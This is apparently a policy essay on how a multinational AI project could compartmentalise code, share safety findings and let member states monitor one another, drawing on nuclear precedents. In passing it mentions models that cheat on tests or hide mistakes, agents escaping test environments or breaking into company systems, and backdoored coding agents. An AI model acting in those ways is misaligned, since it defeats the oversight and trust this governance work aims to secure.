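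A filter modeled on the American review of centrifuge data could compare each answer with the code the user may already read, let through whatever is not new to her, and hold the rest until a person decides whether to release it. She might still obtain a restricted method by splitting her question into pieces that look harmless. The filter would also need access to everything, so the project would have to guard it as closely as the code.

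### The nationality of an agent

A rule that admits only A's nationals does not specify how to treat an AI agent. Suppose A is the United States, and an engineer from C asks an agent to repair a fault that involves code reserved for A. An American company trained the agent, and it runs in A's data centre.

| Test | The agent counts as | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Who trained it | A | It may read the code, and the engineer can ask it what it found |
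| Where it runs | A | The same |
| Who directs it | C | It may not read the code, and may miss the cause of the fault |
| Who will read its work | Everyone on the team | It may read only what the whole team may read |

The first two tests would let anyone get round the restriction by asking an agent. The US deemed-export rules point towards the last test, since they depend on who receives the technology. A workable rule would combine the last two tests and let an agent access only what the person directing it and everyone who will see its work are all allowed to access. An agent working for a mixed team then couldn't read any of A's reserved code, even if an engineer from A directed it.

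A coding agent has no family for C to threaten, but whoever trained it could have hidden instructions in it, for example to copy certain files or weaken B's code. If the agent runs on its developer's servers, the developer also receives every file it reads. B and C would have good reason to insist that the project run its coding agents on its own machines and test them before use, whichever state's engineers were using them.

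With these limits, a national compartment would hinder work more than it did at Los Alamos. AI Brief reports that Anthropic's engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. An engineer from B who cannot read A's code can sometimes ask a colleague for help. But agents now do most of the work, and if hers cannot read the code either, she loses much of its help, while an engineer from A working beside her does not.

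## Sharing or restricting safety findings

An engineer from B who isn't allowed to read A's training code works more slowly, but one who isn't told that the model cheats on its tests may approve a dangerous version for release. Secrecy about safety findings can therefore hurt people outside the project, including citizens of the state that kept the secret. But some findings would help an attacker or a rival, so the project needs to sort them before deciding who receives each one.

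### Four kinds of safety finding

A *warning* is a finding that a model is dangerous or has already done harm. Rogue AI agents broke into companies' systems in the summer of 2026. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, within weeks, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking ability of American models. If one of the joint project's agents broke into a company's systems and A told only its own 120 people, an engineer from B could launch the same agent with the same permissions the next morning. The agent could then break into another company, which might well be in A.

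*Safety methods* make a model less likely to do harm or easier to control, such as a reliable way to stop it from copying itself without human approval. Governments have shared methods of this sort even with an enemy. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons. Americans would have been among the likely victims of an unauthorised Soviet launch. Similarly, if C's engineers never learned how to stop a model from copying itself, the copies could spread to computers in A and B.

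*Evaluation results* are measurements of what a model can do and how often it fails. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's AI Safety Institute, describes a model that completes 83 of 100 tasks. On similar tasks it would probably score between 74 and 89, so another model that scored 87 might be no better. If B's staff saw only the two scores, B could vote to deploy the wrong model.

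Governments sometimes keep such results from everyone. Hsiao (2026) relayed a report, in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, that the administration had told the Commerce Department's testing centre to stop publishing its findings on leading models. Unlike the June directive on Anthropic's models, this order affected Americans as much as foreigners. Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and the centre was still not publishing in November.

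*Attack details* are information that would help someone misuse a model or make it more capable, such as the exact steps of a jailbreak. The engineers who run the finished model need them to repair it. About 15 of the 50 people in serving come from B. If staff from B aren't allowed to see these details, those on duty when an attack starts will have to wake someone from A.

### The argument for sharing across national lines

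Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, point out that national rules may fail to protect even the state that adopts them, because people use AI products across borders and AI accidents abroad can cause harm at home. They recommend that an international safety project make its safety insights public. Member states could own or cheaply license other discoveries that have commercial value.

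A team that lacks a warning may also repeat the error, as staff at Oak Ridge kept handling uranium solutions without knowing the danger. Suppose one of the project's twelve teams finds that a new way of rewarding the model teaches it to hide its mistakes, and each of the other eleven has a 10% chance of trying the same thing within a month. Without a warning, there is about a 69% chance that at least one of them will. Telling only A's staff would put about ten informed people in every team. But they would have to talk their colleagues out of an experiment without explaining why, and the colleagues would soon guess that there was an undisclosed reason.

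B might also take a withheld warning as a sign that A is defecting, though the strength of that evidence depends on the rules. Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A is defecting and that, if it were, it would hide 80% of its warnings.

- If the rules let A hold back warnings for security reasons, an honest A might hide half of them. Discovering a hidden warning would raise B's estimate only to about 15%.
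- If the rules require A to share every warning, an honest A might still fail to pass on 5% through carelessness. The same discovery would raise B's estimate to about 64%.

A strict rule would therefore make it easier for B to interpret A's silence. It would also make an honest mistake more damaging to A, which is one reason to set clear deadlines and keep records of who sent what.

### What findings can reveal

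Some safety findings reveal a capability or a weakness. Researchers who test for dangerous abilities try to get the best performance out of a model, and their techniques can also improve it for other purposes. Bucknall and colleagues cite the instruction to "think step by step", which is useful in tests and now appears in the standing instructions of some models. Developers can also use a test as a target. For example, a state that wants a model that can attack power grids will make faster progress if it can measure how well each version does.

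A safety warning can also contain sensitive information. For example, if an agent escapes from its test environment, a thief may be able to use the record of how it got out to steal the model's weights.

To judge how serious these dangers are between rivals, Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of safety work:

| Area | Advances AI capabilities generally | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives the rival a chance to do harm |
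|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are the safest to share because they mostly contain what all sides already know. They include a common definition of an AI incident and an agreement on what to report to whom, so a system for sharing warnings would also count as a protocol.

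Verification means checking a claim someone has already made, such as one about how much computing a training run used. The parties can limit in advance what the check will reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let one another fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The worst danger is that one side hides a backdoor in the checking system and uses it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the system in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

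Sharing evaluations carries more risk, mainly because some of them test whether a model can help with weapons or hacking. Rival states could start with tests for false or biased answers, which do not involve national secrets. Sharing infrastructure is riskier still, since a state could use computers meant for safety research to build something harmful.

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and they do not weigh the risks against the benefits. They also leave out new ways of training a model to be safer, where the overlap with capability is greatest. If C learned such a method in the joint project, C could use it to improve its own models, but those models would also be safer, which A and B should want. Sharing a method that added much capability and very little safety would be harder to justify.

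The objection to sharing warnings is mostly about detail, and a tear line (a short version without the sensitive parts) would usually address it. The short version would still need to include a reason. Engineers who are told only to stop using one grading program may write another with the same flaw, but if they know that the model cheats whenever it can see the checks, they can avoid the flaw in any program they write.

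### Joint tests by national institutes

Government institutes already test models together, in a network that does not include China. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the network's ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

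The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first testing exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes it as a proof of concept that used a single general-purpose model. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The American and British institutes also tested OpenAI's o1 together before its deployment and published a report in December 2024.

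The third exercise tested AI agents in two parts. Its full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), shows most clearly who had access to what. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

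The institutes used 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks. Kenya wrote ten of them, and the rest came from public collections. Some tasks were direct requests to do something harmful. In others, the agent was given a harmless job that required reading a file with a malicious instruction hidden in it. The agents' tools were simulated, so no real money moved if an agent agreed to transfer someone's funds.

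Singapore ran these tests on two models, one with published weights and one without. The other institutes helped translate the tasks into eight languages and reviewed records of what the agents did, including their reasoning and tool use. Most therefore did not need to run the models themselves, though France and South Korea also tried their own variations. The report, which is mainly about how to test agents, explains the tests in detail but does not name the models.

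A joint AI project could divide its evaluations similarly. A small multinational team would run the tests where the weights are stored, and reviewers from every member state would read the records. Fewer people could read the record of a jailbreak, though, because it contains the attack. The exercise does not show whether rivals could do this, since the network's members are mostly friendly with one another and most of the tasks were already public.

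National institutes answer to their governments. NIST (2026), the parent body of the American centre, said the centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. The United States is still a member, but Seah and colleagues do not list it among the participants in the third exercise. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings. If B had relied on this centre for its knowledge of the joint model, one decision in Washington could have cut B off from all of it. The project should own its test results and give them to all its members at the same time.

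### Access for outside researchers

In 2023, Ho and colleagues thought that an international safety project might struggle to get access to the models it needed to study. Companies had strong commercial reasons to refuse, because researchers might copy the weights, distil the model or work out how the developer had made it.

Ho and colleagues proposed limiting membership, keeping some information separate and giving researchers only the access their work required. People who design tests or look for ways round safeguards can often work by sending the model questions. Interpretability researchers need more access than that, but Ho and colleagues thought they might not need the weights of the newest model.

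The companies have since changed their position. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September with more than 100 signatories, welcomes calls by leading AI companies to place outside evaluators inside their organisations. These evaluators would examine training, safeguards and serious incidents as well as the models. The signatories want them to keep full editorial control and refuse any payment that depends on what they find. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) likewise assumes that the companies are committed to access, and discusses how to make the results useful.

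A joint project would have its own model, so it would not have to negotiate with a company for access. A weight enclave would let researchers study the model's internal workings without taking a copy, but the project would still have to decide what they could tell colleagues from other states.

### Rules for reporting

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the most detailed design for reporting, and assumes a project run by the US government alone. Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list, and each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) grew by a set factor. In the company policies the paper compares, that factor was two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind. If effective compute grew a hundredfold, these rules would trigger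 six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind.

Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run. They would have to justify the halt in writing within the hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. If each of the 300 staff caused one needless one-hour halt every ten years, the project would lose about 30 hours a year, or 0.3% of its time. A saboteur could cause many more halts, so Hastings-Woodhouse also considers allowing staff only to request a halt, though the project might then act too late.

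The one-hour limit applies to halts. Other warnings could have a deadline for reaching the project's leadership, perhaps 24 hours after discovery, but this is only a suggestion. The deadline should be short enough that nobody has time to consult a ministry in their home country before reporting.

Warnings also need a route that avoids national chains of command. If four people must each forward a warning and each does so 90% of the time, about a third of warnings will never arrive. Hastings-Woodhouse cites CRITIC as one model, an American system that sends urgent intelligence to all its recipients at once. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. For slower disputes, she recommends a panel like one at the US nuclear regulator, where three people review an employee's safety concern, ideally from outside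 that employee's chain of command.

Both ideas would need changes for a project with several member states, and these are again suggestions. One safety officer from each state could receive every urgent warning at the same time. The review panel could have one member from each of A, B and C. Any one member could send a warning to all the staff, since a needless warning takes up only a little of their attention. Releasing attack details should require at least two votes, because a release can't be undone.

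ISED sets out different levels of disclosure for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers. Evaluators could send the steps of a jailbreak securely to the model's developer or to institutes in the network, and give the public only a general description. If the governments are rivals, sending them the steps would be a mistake, because each could use the steps against the others' systems. A mixed compartment should hold the steps instead.

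The guidance does not say when the steps should become available to more people. The project could borrow from software security, where researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. It could release the steps to all its staff after 90 days or once it has repaired every running copy of the model, whichever comes first. It would need exceptions for attacks that also work on other developers' models and for flaws that nobody knows how to fix.

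Safety findings won't be shared if people are afraid to report them. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, US law protects government contractors who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but that is hard to prove for a risk nobody has seen before. She discusses a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. She also recommends letting employees report through a representative so they can stay anonymous.

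An American law would do little to protect an engineer from B who reports a breach by B. Her government could end her secondment, and she might then lose the right to live in the host state, as some Russian scientists at CERN did. The founding treaty could guarantee her job and give her family the right to live in another member state, though this too is only a suggestion. Anonymity would protect her less than it would in a national project, because if only B's citizens in one team could have seen the breach, B would have seven or eight people to question.

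## Whether national compartments defeat mutual monitoring

Protecting people who report a breach is only useful if someone could notice the breach. The main objection to national compartments is that people from B and C cannot monitor work that A reserves for its own nationals. This objection assumes that mixed staff deter cheating, an idea that comes from nuclear policy.

### Where the idea comes from

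In early 1946 the US government asked a small group of advisers how countries could use atomic energy without starting an arms race. Its chair was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, and its members included Oppenheimer. They worked for a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department, so people usually call their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

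The advisers first considered letting each country run its own atomic plants under international inspection, and decided that inspection alone would fail. By one estimate, a single gaseous diffusion plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as instruments. Few good scientists would want the job. The inspectors would also fall behind the operators in knowledge, because the operators could hide discoveries they meant to use to evade inspection. The controlling body therefore had to be "as well and as thoroughly informed about the operations as are the operators themselves".

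The advisers proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. It would license safer reactors to individual countries and send its own researchers to work in their laboratories, where they would also serve as inspectors. Its engineers would observe licensed power stations while advising the operators. The advisers expected this to work much better than sending people only to inspect.

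The Authority would recruit from many countries, but the advisers did not rely on its staff to watch one another. They thought a varied staff would help each country feel closely connected to the Authority. To protect against a host country seizing a plant, they wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries, so that others would have similar ones on their own territory. They wrote that even a United Nations guard could be "little more than a token". The 1946 report therefore supports only one part of the modern claim, that people who do the work make better monitors than people who visit. Governments never adopted the plan.

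The rest of the claim appears in *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), a report from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. The agency had asked a group of experts whether countries should share sensitive plants instead of each building their own. The group concluded that multinational staff put all participants "under a greater degree of scrutiny from peers and partners" and might also make it harder for the host country to take over the plant. Its chairman, Bruno Pellaud, a former head of the agency's inspections, repeated the point when he presented the report, according to the IAEA's *Expert Group Releases Findings on Multilateral Nuclear Approaches*. The group also suggested that the agency might be able to inspect such plants less.

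The experts argued briefly that people in a multinational team have different nationalities and interests, so it is "reasonable to assume" that material is less likely to disappear, provided the team members do not collude. The experts also noted that earlier studies had reached no specific conclusions about multinational enrichment plants, because few people worried about the technology at the time.

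The IAEA group did not think every partner should see everything, since wider access makes sensitive technology more likely to spread. In Eurodif, a joint enrichment company, France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran shared the cost and output of a plant in France, but only France held the sensitive technology and ran the plant, which was in effect a national compartment. The group preferred this arrangement for partners who did not already have the technology, and Urenco's shared approach for partners who did.

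Restricting access makes sense if the main danger is that partners will acquire the technology. France already had nuclear weapons, so its partners had little reason to worry that it would secretly divert uranium to get them. But their lack of access became a problem when Eurodif needed to replace its ageing process, because they could not see a detailed technical assessment of the options and had to rely on France's. In a joint AI project, B and C would be in a similar position if A closed the training code to them and then told them a new model was safe.

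### The photographer who noticed Khan

There is much less evidence on whether colleagues notice breaches. One well-documented case concerns Frits Veerman, a technical photographer who worked with A. Q. Khan at FDO, the Dutch centrifuge subcontractor. Veerman later told investigators that in mid-1975 Khan asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home.

The Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a memo on how the authorities treated Veerman, reconstructs what he did next. In 1975 he phoned FDO's parent company anonymously and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. He saw no sign that anyone had acted, so he phoned again. In 1976, during a car journey, he told his manager he was surprised that a foreign colleague had come across information that Veerman himself had needed vetting to see. He kept his remarks vague because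 he knew Khan and the manager got on well.

FDO's directors did not hear Veerman's suspicions in full until September 1976, with an officer of the Dutch security service present. By then Khan had left for good. In 1977 Veerman showed FDO a letter in which Khan asked him for photographs of secret material. According to Veerman, a director said it would be better to burn the letter, because it could be dangerous for FDO if the police got it.

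FDO dismissed Veerman in 1978, saying it had too little work for him. In 1986 the Dutch ombudsman found no direct link between the dismissal and what he had told the security service. The Dutch Whistleblowers Authority later found it plausible that he had lost his job because of his reports. Urenco (2020) responded to the authority's findings by saying it now has a reporting channel for employees who feel unable to raise concerns directly.

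Veerman's case supports the idea that people notice things when they work together. Khan asked him for something that no legitimate task required, and only a colleague would have received that request. But the case is weak evidence that foreign engineers would catch a host government breaking a treaty, because Veerman was a citizen of the host state and noticed a leak by one man.

Foreign staff have a reasonable chance of hearing about A's defection if it requires many people's cooperation, but a much smaller chance if three trusted engineers can do it alone. Khan needed a photographer, whereas Klaus Fuchs could pass on what he learned at Los Alamos without his colleagues' help. AI agents probably reduce the number of people needed for a defection, since they can now do work that once required a team.

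In another respect, foreign colleagues would be better placed than Veerman was. The company he reported to had reasons not to want to know, whereas an engineer from B who suspected A could report to her own government, which would very much want to hear from her.

### What economists say about watching colleagues

*Monitoring Agents with Other Agents* (Varian 1989) examines when it is worthwhile to let people monitor one another, using the Grameen Bank of Bangladesh as an example. The bank lent to poor people in small groups, and if one borrower did not repay, the others could lose their own loans. Members could see how a neighbour was using the money far more easily than the bank could, and they had a reason to care. Both conditions would hold for B's engineers if they worked on the training code, because they would be reading it anyway and their country would lose if A cheated.

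Winter (2006), in *Co-location and Incentives*, analysed what an organisation gains by moving people from private offices into shared rooms. In his model, an employer can benefit when colleagues see more of each other's effort, and teams organised around a whole process do better than teams organised by function. This suggests that need-to-know rules weaken monitoring even if they ignore nationality, since separating the data teams from the reinforcement learning teams leaves each group knowing less about what the other is doing. But Winter was concerned with people who might not work hard, and an engineer who is secretly helping A to defect may work very hard.

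Mixed staff may deter cheating even if they are not known to have detected any. *Non-Monitoring Monitoring in Teams* (Park and Song, 2025) models an employer who promises a large bonus to anyone who reports a colleague for shirking. Workers know that shirking would give their colleagues a reason to start watching, so nobody shirks and nobody has to watch. Joint nuclear plants could likewise have no known detections because their staff deterred cheating, but they would also have none if the staff had missed all the cheating that took place.

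The bonus in this model also depends on the team succeeding. If A took the finished AI model and closed the project, there might be no money left to pay the engineer who had warned everyone, so B's government would have to promise the reward itself.

Collusion is a more serious difficulty. The economist Jean Tirole analysed it in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), using a model in which an owner hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The worker can pay the supervisor to keep quiet, so the owner has to make honest reporting worth more to the supervisor than the bribe. In a joint AI project, A could offer B's government a private copy of the AI model in return for silence. No bonus for B's engineers would outweigh that offer. A would still have to secure C's silence, or hope that C's engineers noticed nothing.

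### The objection in three steps

The objection to national compartments is an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. People can notice a breach only if they can see the work in which it happens.
2. A national compartment removes foreign staff from the work that matters most.
3. So a national compartment removes mutual monitoring where the project most needs it.

The first premise is mostly right, though some breaches leave signs outside the compartment. A secret training run, for example, takes up chips that other teams then cannot use. An engineer from C who schedules the computers might notice unexplained computing hours, even if she has never read any of A's code. Inspectors and automatic records could reveal other signs.

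The second premise depends on which work A restricts to its own nationals. The work A most wants to protect from leaks is not always the work in which it could cheat. Suppose A restricts one valuable training method, but six custodians from all three states still look after the stored weights. B and C can no longer see the method, but their custodians can still see whether anyone copies the weights.

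The two kinds of work overlap most in the training code and data. A could train the shared model to favour A, for example to give B's ministries slightly worse advice on trade negotiations. The evidence would be in the examples and grading programs that A's engineers used. Someone who read the code every day might notice it, but someone who could only test the finished model might never ask the question that would reveal the bias. A also has stronger reasons to keep this material secret than any other, so choosing a harmless subject for the compartment is not enough alone to avoid the objection.

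### Four designs compared

A simple calculation helps separate the effect of a compartment's size from that of its members' nationality. It again assumes that each reader has a one in a thousand chance of leaking in a given year.

Suppose that A defects, and that each foreign colleague in the relevant team has a 5% chance of noticing and reporting it. With *f* foreign colleagues, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95ᶠ. An ordinary team of 25 includes fifteen foreign colleagues, so the chance of detection is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. Both the 0.1% and the 5% are invented, and nobody has good data to replace them.

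| Design | Readers | Foreign colleagues in the team | Chance of a leak in a year | Chance of detecting A's defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full openness | 300 | 15 | 26% | 54% |
| Mixed compartment | 25 | 15 | 2.5% | 54% |
| National compartment | 25 | 0 | 2.5% | 0% |
| National compartment with two foreign liaison staff | 27 | 2 | 2.7% | 10% |

In the national compartment, A has replaced the fifteen foreigners with its own people, so the team can still do its work. The two liaison staff, one from B and one from C, join the team and can read all its material.

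On these assumptions, the risk of a leak depends on how many people can read the code, and their nationalities affect only the chance of detection. Closing the code to the other eleven teams cuts the risk of a leak to about a tenth without reducing the chance of detection. Replacing the fifteen foreigners then eliminates any chance of detection without making a leak less likely. The objection is therefore a good argument against national compartments, but not against small compartments of mixed nationality.

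The table slightly understates the benefit of full openness, because the 165 foreigners in other teams could also look at the code. If each of them had a one in a thousand chance of noticing the breach, the chance of detection would rise from 54% to 61%, which is a small gain for ten times the risk of a leak.

### If foreign staff are more likely to leak

A would probably reject the assumption that everyone is equally likely to leak. It might argue that B and C put pressure on their citizens, making foreign readers of A's code ten times as risky as its own. If each of the fifteen foreign readers in the mixed compartment has a one in a hundred chance of leaking in a given year, that compartment's risk rises from 2.5% to about 15%. The risk under full openness rises to 85%, while the national compartment's stays at 2.5%, or 4.4% with the two liaison staff.

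A's preference for a national compartment is now much easier to defend. The mixed compartment has a risk of a leak about 12 percentage points higher than the national one, and a chance of detecting a defection, if one happens, 54 points higher. Suppose a leak and an undetected defection would do equal harm, and that detecting a defection in time would prevent the harm. The mixed compartment is then better only if A's chance of defecting in a given year is more than about 23%. If an undetected defection would be five times as harmful as a leak, the threshold falls to about 5%.

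The member states will disagree about that number. A thinks it knows its own intentions and will regard even 5% as an insult, while B and C have to allow for A's next government as well as its present one.

Rivalry makes states more likely to defect and their engineers more likely to pass on what they read, so it does not clearly favour either design. If each foreign reader had a 5% chance of leaking in a given year, the mixed compartment would have a 54% annual risk of a leak. If a leak and a defection did equal harm, A would have to be almost certain to defect before the mixed compartment was worthwhile. Two states that expect this much theft from each other should probably not write training code together.

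The calculation also treats A's chance of defecting as fixed. If A expects a better than even chance of being caught, it may decide not to try. The mixed compartment then prevents some defections, though no one can count them.

A could also accept fewer than fifteen foreigners. When the first foreign colleague replaces one of A's nationals, the chance of detection rises by 5 percentage points and the risk of a leak by 0.9 points. The fifteenth raises the chance of detection by only 2.4 points but still raises the risk of a leak by 0.8 points. With five foreigners in a team of 25, the project would have a 23% chance of detection and a 6.8% risk of a leak, which might be a compromise both sides could accept.

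This compromise works only if people leak independently. If B's government orders its citizens to report what they read, one obedient engineer is enough. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that B gives such an order and they obey. The annual risk from B is then about 10% whether it has one reader in the team or eight. Reducing the number from eight to one would remove most of B's ability to monitor A and leave the risk almost unchanged. To protect the code from such an order, A has to exclude all of B's citizens or accept that B may learn what is in it.

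### How much could fifteen colleagues really see?

The 54% chance of detection assumes that each colleague has an independent chance of noticing the breach. In practice, A would plan its defection so that none of them could see it. Suppose the breach has a 50% chance of leaving a visible trace in the team's work, and each foreign colleague has a 10% chance of spotting and reporting a trace if there is one. Each person's overall chance is still 5%, but the team's chance of detection falls from 54% to 40%, because in half the cases there is nothing to find.

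The two liaison staff lose much less, from 9.8% to 9.5%. If the chance of a visible trace were only 10%, and each person had a 50% chance of reporting one, fifteen colleagues would detect the breach 10% of the time and two would do so 7.5% of the time. Adding more people helps little when they all depend on A making the same mistake.

The colleagues' expertise matters as much as their number. A liaison officer who has never trained a model may spend a year in the team without recognising a suspicious change to the code. If B and C send diplomats with a 1% chance each, the chance of detection is 2%. If they send senior engineers who review every change and have a 20% chance each, it is 36%, about the same as with nine ordinary colleagues. The Acheson-Lilienthal advisers likewise thought a monitor had to know as much as the operator. This creates a difficulty for A, because the best monitors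 could also do the most with the code at home.

Somebody who notices a breach must also be willing to report it. If half of those who would have reported it stay silent, the fifteen colleagues' chance of detection drops to 32%. Veerman hesitated to report a single colleague who was friendly with his boss. An engineer from B would be accusing the government that issued her visa, perhaps on the evidence of one odd file. She may also assume that one of the fourteen other foreigners on the team must have seen it.

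She may also be wrong. If each of the fifteen has a 2% chance per year of reporting a breach that never happened, there would be a false alarm in about one year in four. If A's chance of defecting is 5% a year, only about one alarm in ten would be true. The project would need a way to investigate a report quietly before B and C accuse A of breaking the treaty. Otherwise the engineers will learn that raising a concern causes a diplomatic crisis, and fewer of them will do it.

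Collusion lowers the chance of detection further. If eight of the fifteen come from B and A has secured B's silence, the seven from C still have a 30% chance of catching A. With only one liaison officer from each state, the chance would fall to 5%. B and C should therefore want seats in the same compartments, even where one of them could represent the other.

A national compartment also contains A's own citizens, who might report a breach, so the zero in the table is too pessimistic. If each of the 25 had a 0.2% chance of exposing A's defection, there would be about a 5% chance that at least one did. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and giving them ways to report that even intense state surveillance would not detect. They also propose that international inspectors interview staff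 in neutral places. They consider both measures highly feasible and think governments could introduce them within a year.

If such protection raised each person's chance of exposing the breach to 1%, the national compartment would have a 22% chance of exposing it, twice that of two ordinary liaison officers. This may be optimistic, because A could choose the 25 for their loyalty and prosecute anyone who talked, although those 25 would also know the most.

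### Defection outside the team

A might cheat outside the project. It could train a secret model in a government laboratory, using methods its engineers had learned on the project. Foreign colleagues would then see very little under any of the four designs. At most, they might notice that several of A's best engineers had left for jobs they would not describe. If 60% of the ways A might defect bypass the team completely, the chance of detection with a mixed compartment falls from 54% to 21%. Better monitoring inside the project would give A more reason to cheat outside it.

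A joint project can even make secret work easier to hide. The IAEA group warned of this risk for enrichment plants in countries that did not already have the technology. A declared plant gives the host know-how and an innocent explanation for its purchases and research. Similarly, A could order chips for the joint project and send some to its own laboratory.

The 1946 advisers' partial answer was to forbid countries from mining uranium or building dangerous plants outside the Authority, whatever the purpose. Any such mine or plant would then be a warning in itself, and nobody would have to prove what its owner intended. A treaty for a joint AI project could likewise forbid member states from training large models anywhere else. Looking for secret training would not require B's engineers to read A's code. Scher and Thiergart would mainly track AI chips, because relatively few companies are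 involved in making them and secret data centres may be hard to find.

An open seizure by A would be a different problem, because everyone would notice it at once. The IAEA group describes how a host could expel the foreign staff, leave the treaty and run the plant alone. Multinational staff can make this harder if the host needs them. Urenco eventually concentrated plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacturing in the Netherlands and research in Germany. A country that left could have kept its existing plant running, but it would have struggled to make or improve centrifuges.

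The same would be true of a mixed team of 25. If A expelled the foreigners, it would keep the code but only ten of the people who knew how to work on it. If the team were a national compartment, A would keep all 25. B and C therefore have good reason to want their engineers working on the training code, even if those engineers never catch anyone cheating.

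## Checking work that one is not allowed to read

If A fills its training-code team with 25 of its own nationals, B and C lose the engineers who might have noticed a breach. Supporters of national compartments reply that B and C could still check the team's work without reading it. Arms inspectors have had to do something similar for decades, because states that let them into weapons plants still have secrets to protect.

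### Managed access at chemical plants

Members of the treaty that bans chemical weapons can demand a *challenge inspection* of a site in another member state. The inspectors then get *managed access*, which means that they negotiate with the host over what they may see. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out the steps:

1. The host learns which site the inspectors want to see at least 12 hours before they arrive in the country.
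2. The two sides agree on a boundary around the site, and the inspectors watch the vehicles leaving it.
3. The host must let the team inside within 108 hours of its arrival.
4. The host may put away papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to whether certain listed substances are present. It can also ask the inspectors to choose a set number of buildings instead of searching them all.
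5. Where the host refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that nothing forbidden is going on. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway.

Inspectors could count chips, follow cables and read electricity meters in one of A's data centres while A kept its screens covered. If A were doing something forbidden in one of the site's 20 halls, and the inspectors could choose five to enter, they would have a 25% chance of entering that hall.

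Managed access would work less well for software than for chemicals. A nerve agent can leave traces that a laboratory finds long afterwards, but A could delete files in the five days or so between the notice and the inspection. Logging off the computers would also hide most of what the inspectors had come to check. The rules let inspectors check vehicles leaving the site but exempt people leaving on foot, who could carry out a copy of the weights on a drive.

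No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so most of the evidence on managed access comes from exercises.

### A green light or a red light

Britain and Norway ran exercises to find out whether a country without nuclear weapons could confirm that another country had dismantled one, without learning how to build one. Their joint report, *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), describes an *information barrier*, a device that takes a secret measurement of an object and shows the inspector only whether the object passed.

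The device had a gamma radiation detector and an electronic unit that compared the readings with those expected from the declared material. A green light meant that the material was present, and a red light meant that there was too little of it or none. The unit then deleted the data. Engineers from both countries designed the device together, because otherwise neither side would have had much reason to trust the result. They used ordinary commercial parts, and inspectors could ask the host to replace a module so that they could take the original away and examine it.

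In June 2009 the two countries tested the device in Norway with their roles reversed. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear power, and Britain played "Luvania", which had no nuclear weapons. Torland took apart a mock bomb that contained radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. It took away the inspectors' phones and watches, gave them numbered notepads and read their notes before they left. The inspectors put seals on containers and doors and added glitter glue, which sets in a random pattern that is hard to copy. They later compared photographs of the patterns to see whether anyone had replaced a seal.

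The light was green all four times, and the inspectors were highly confident that they had followed the same object from start to finish. But they could not prove that the object had been a bomb of the declared type, which Norway and the United Kingdom call the "initialization problem". Some seals also peeled off the painted walls, and Torland had so few staff that inspectors could sometimes take measurements unsupervised.

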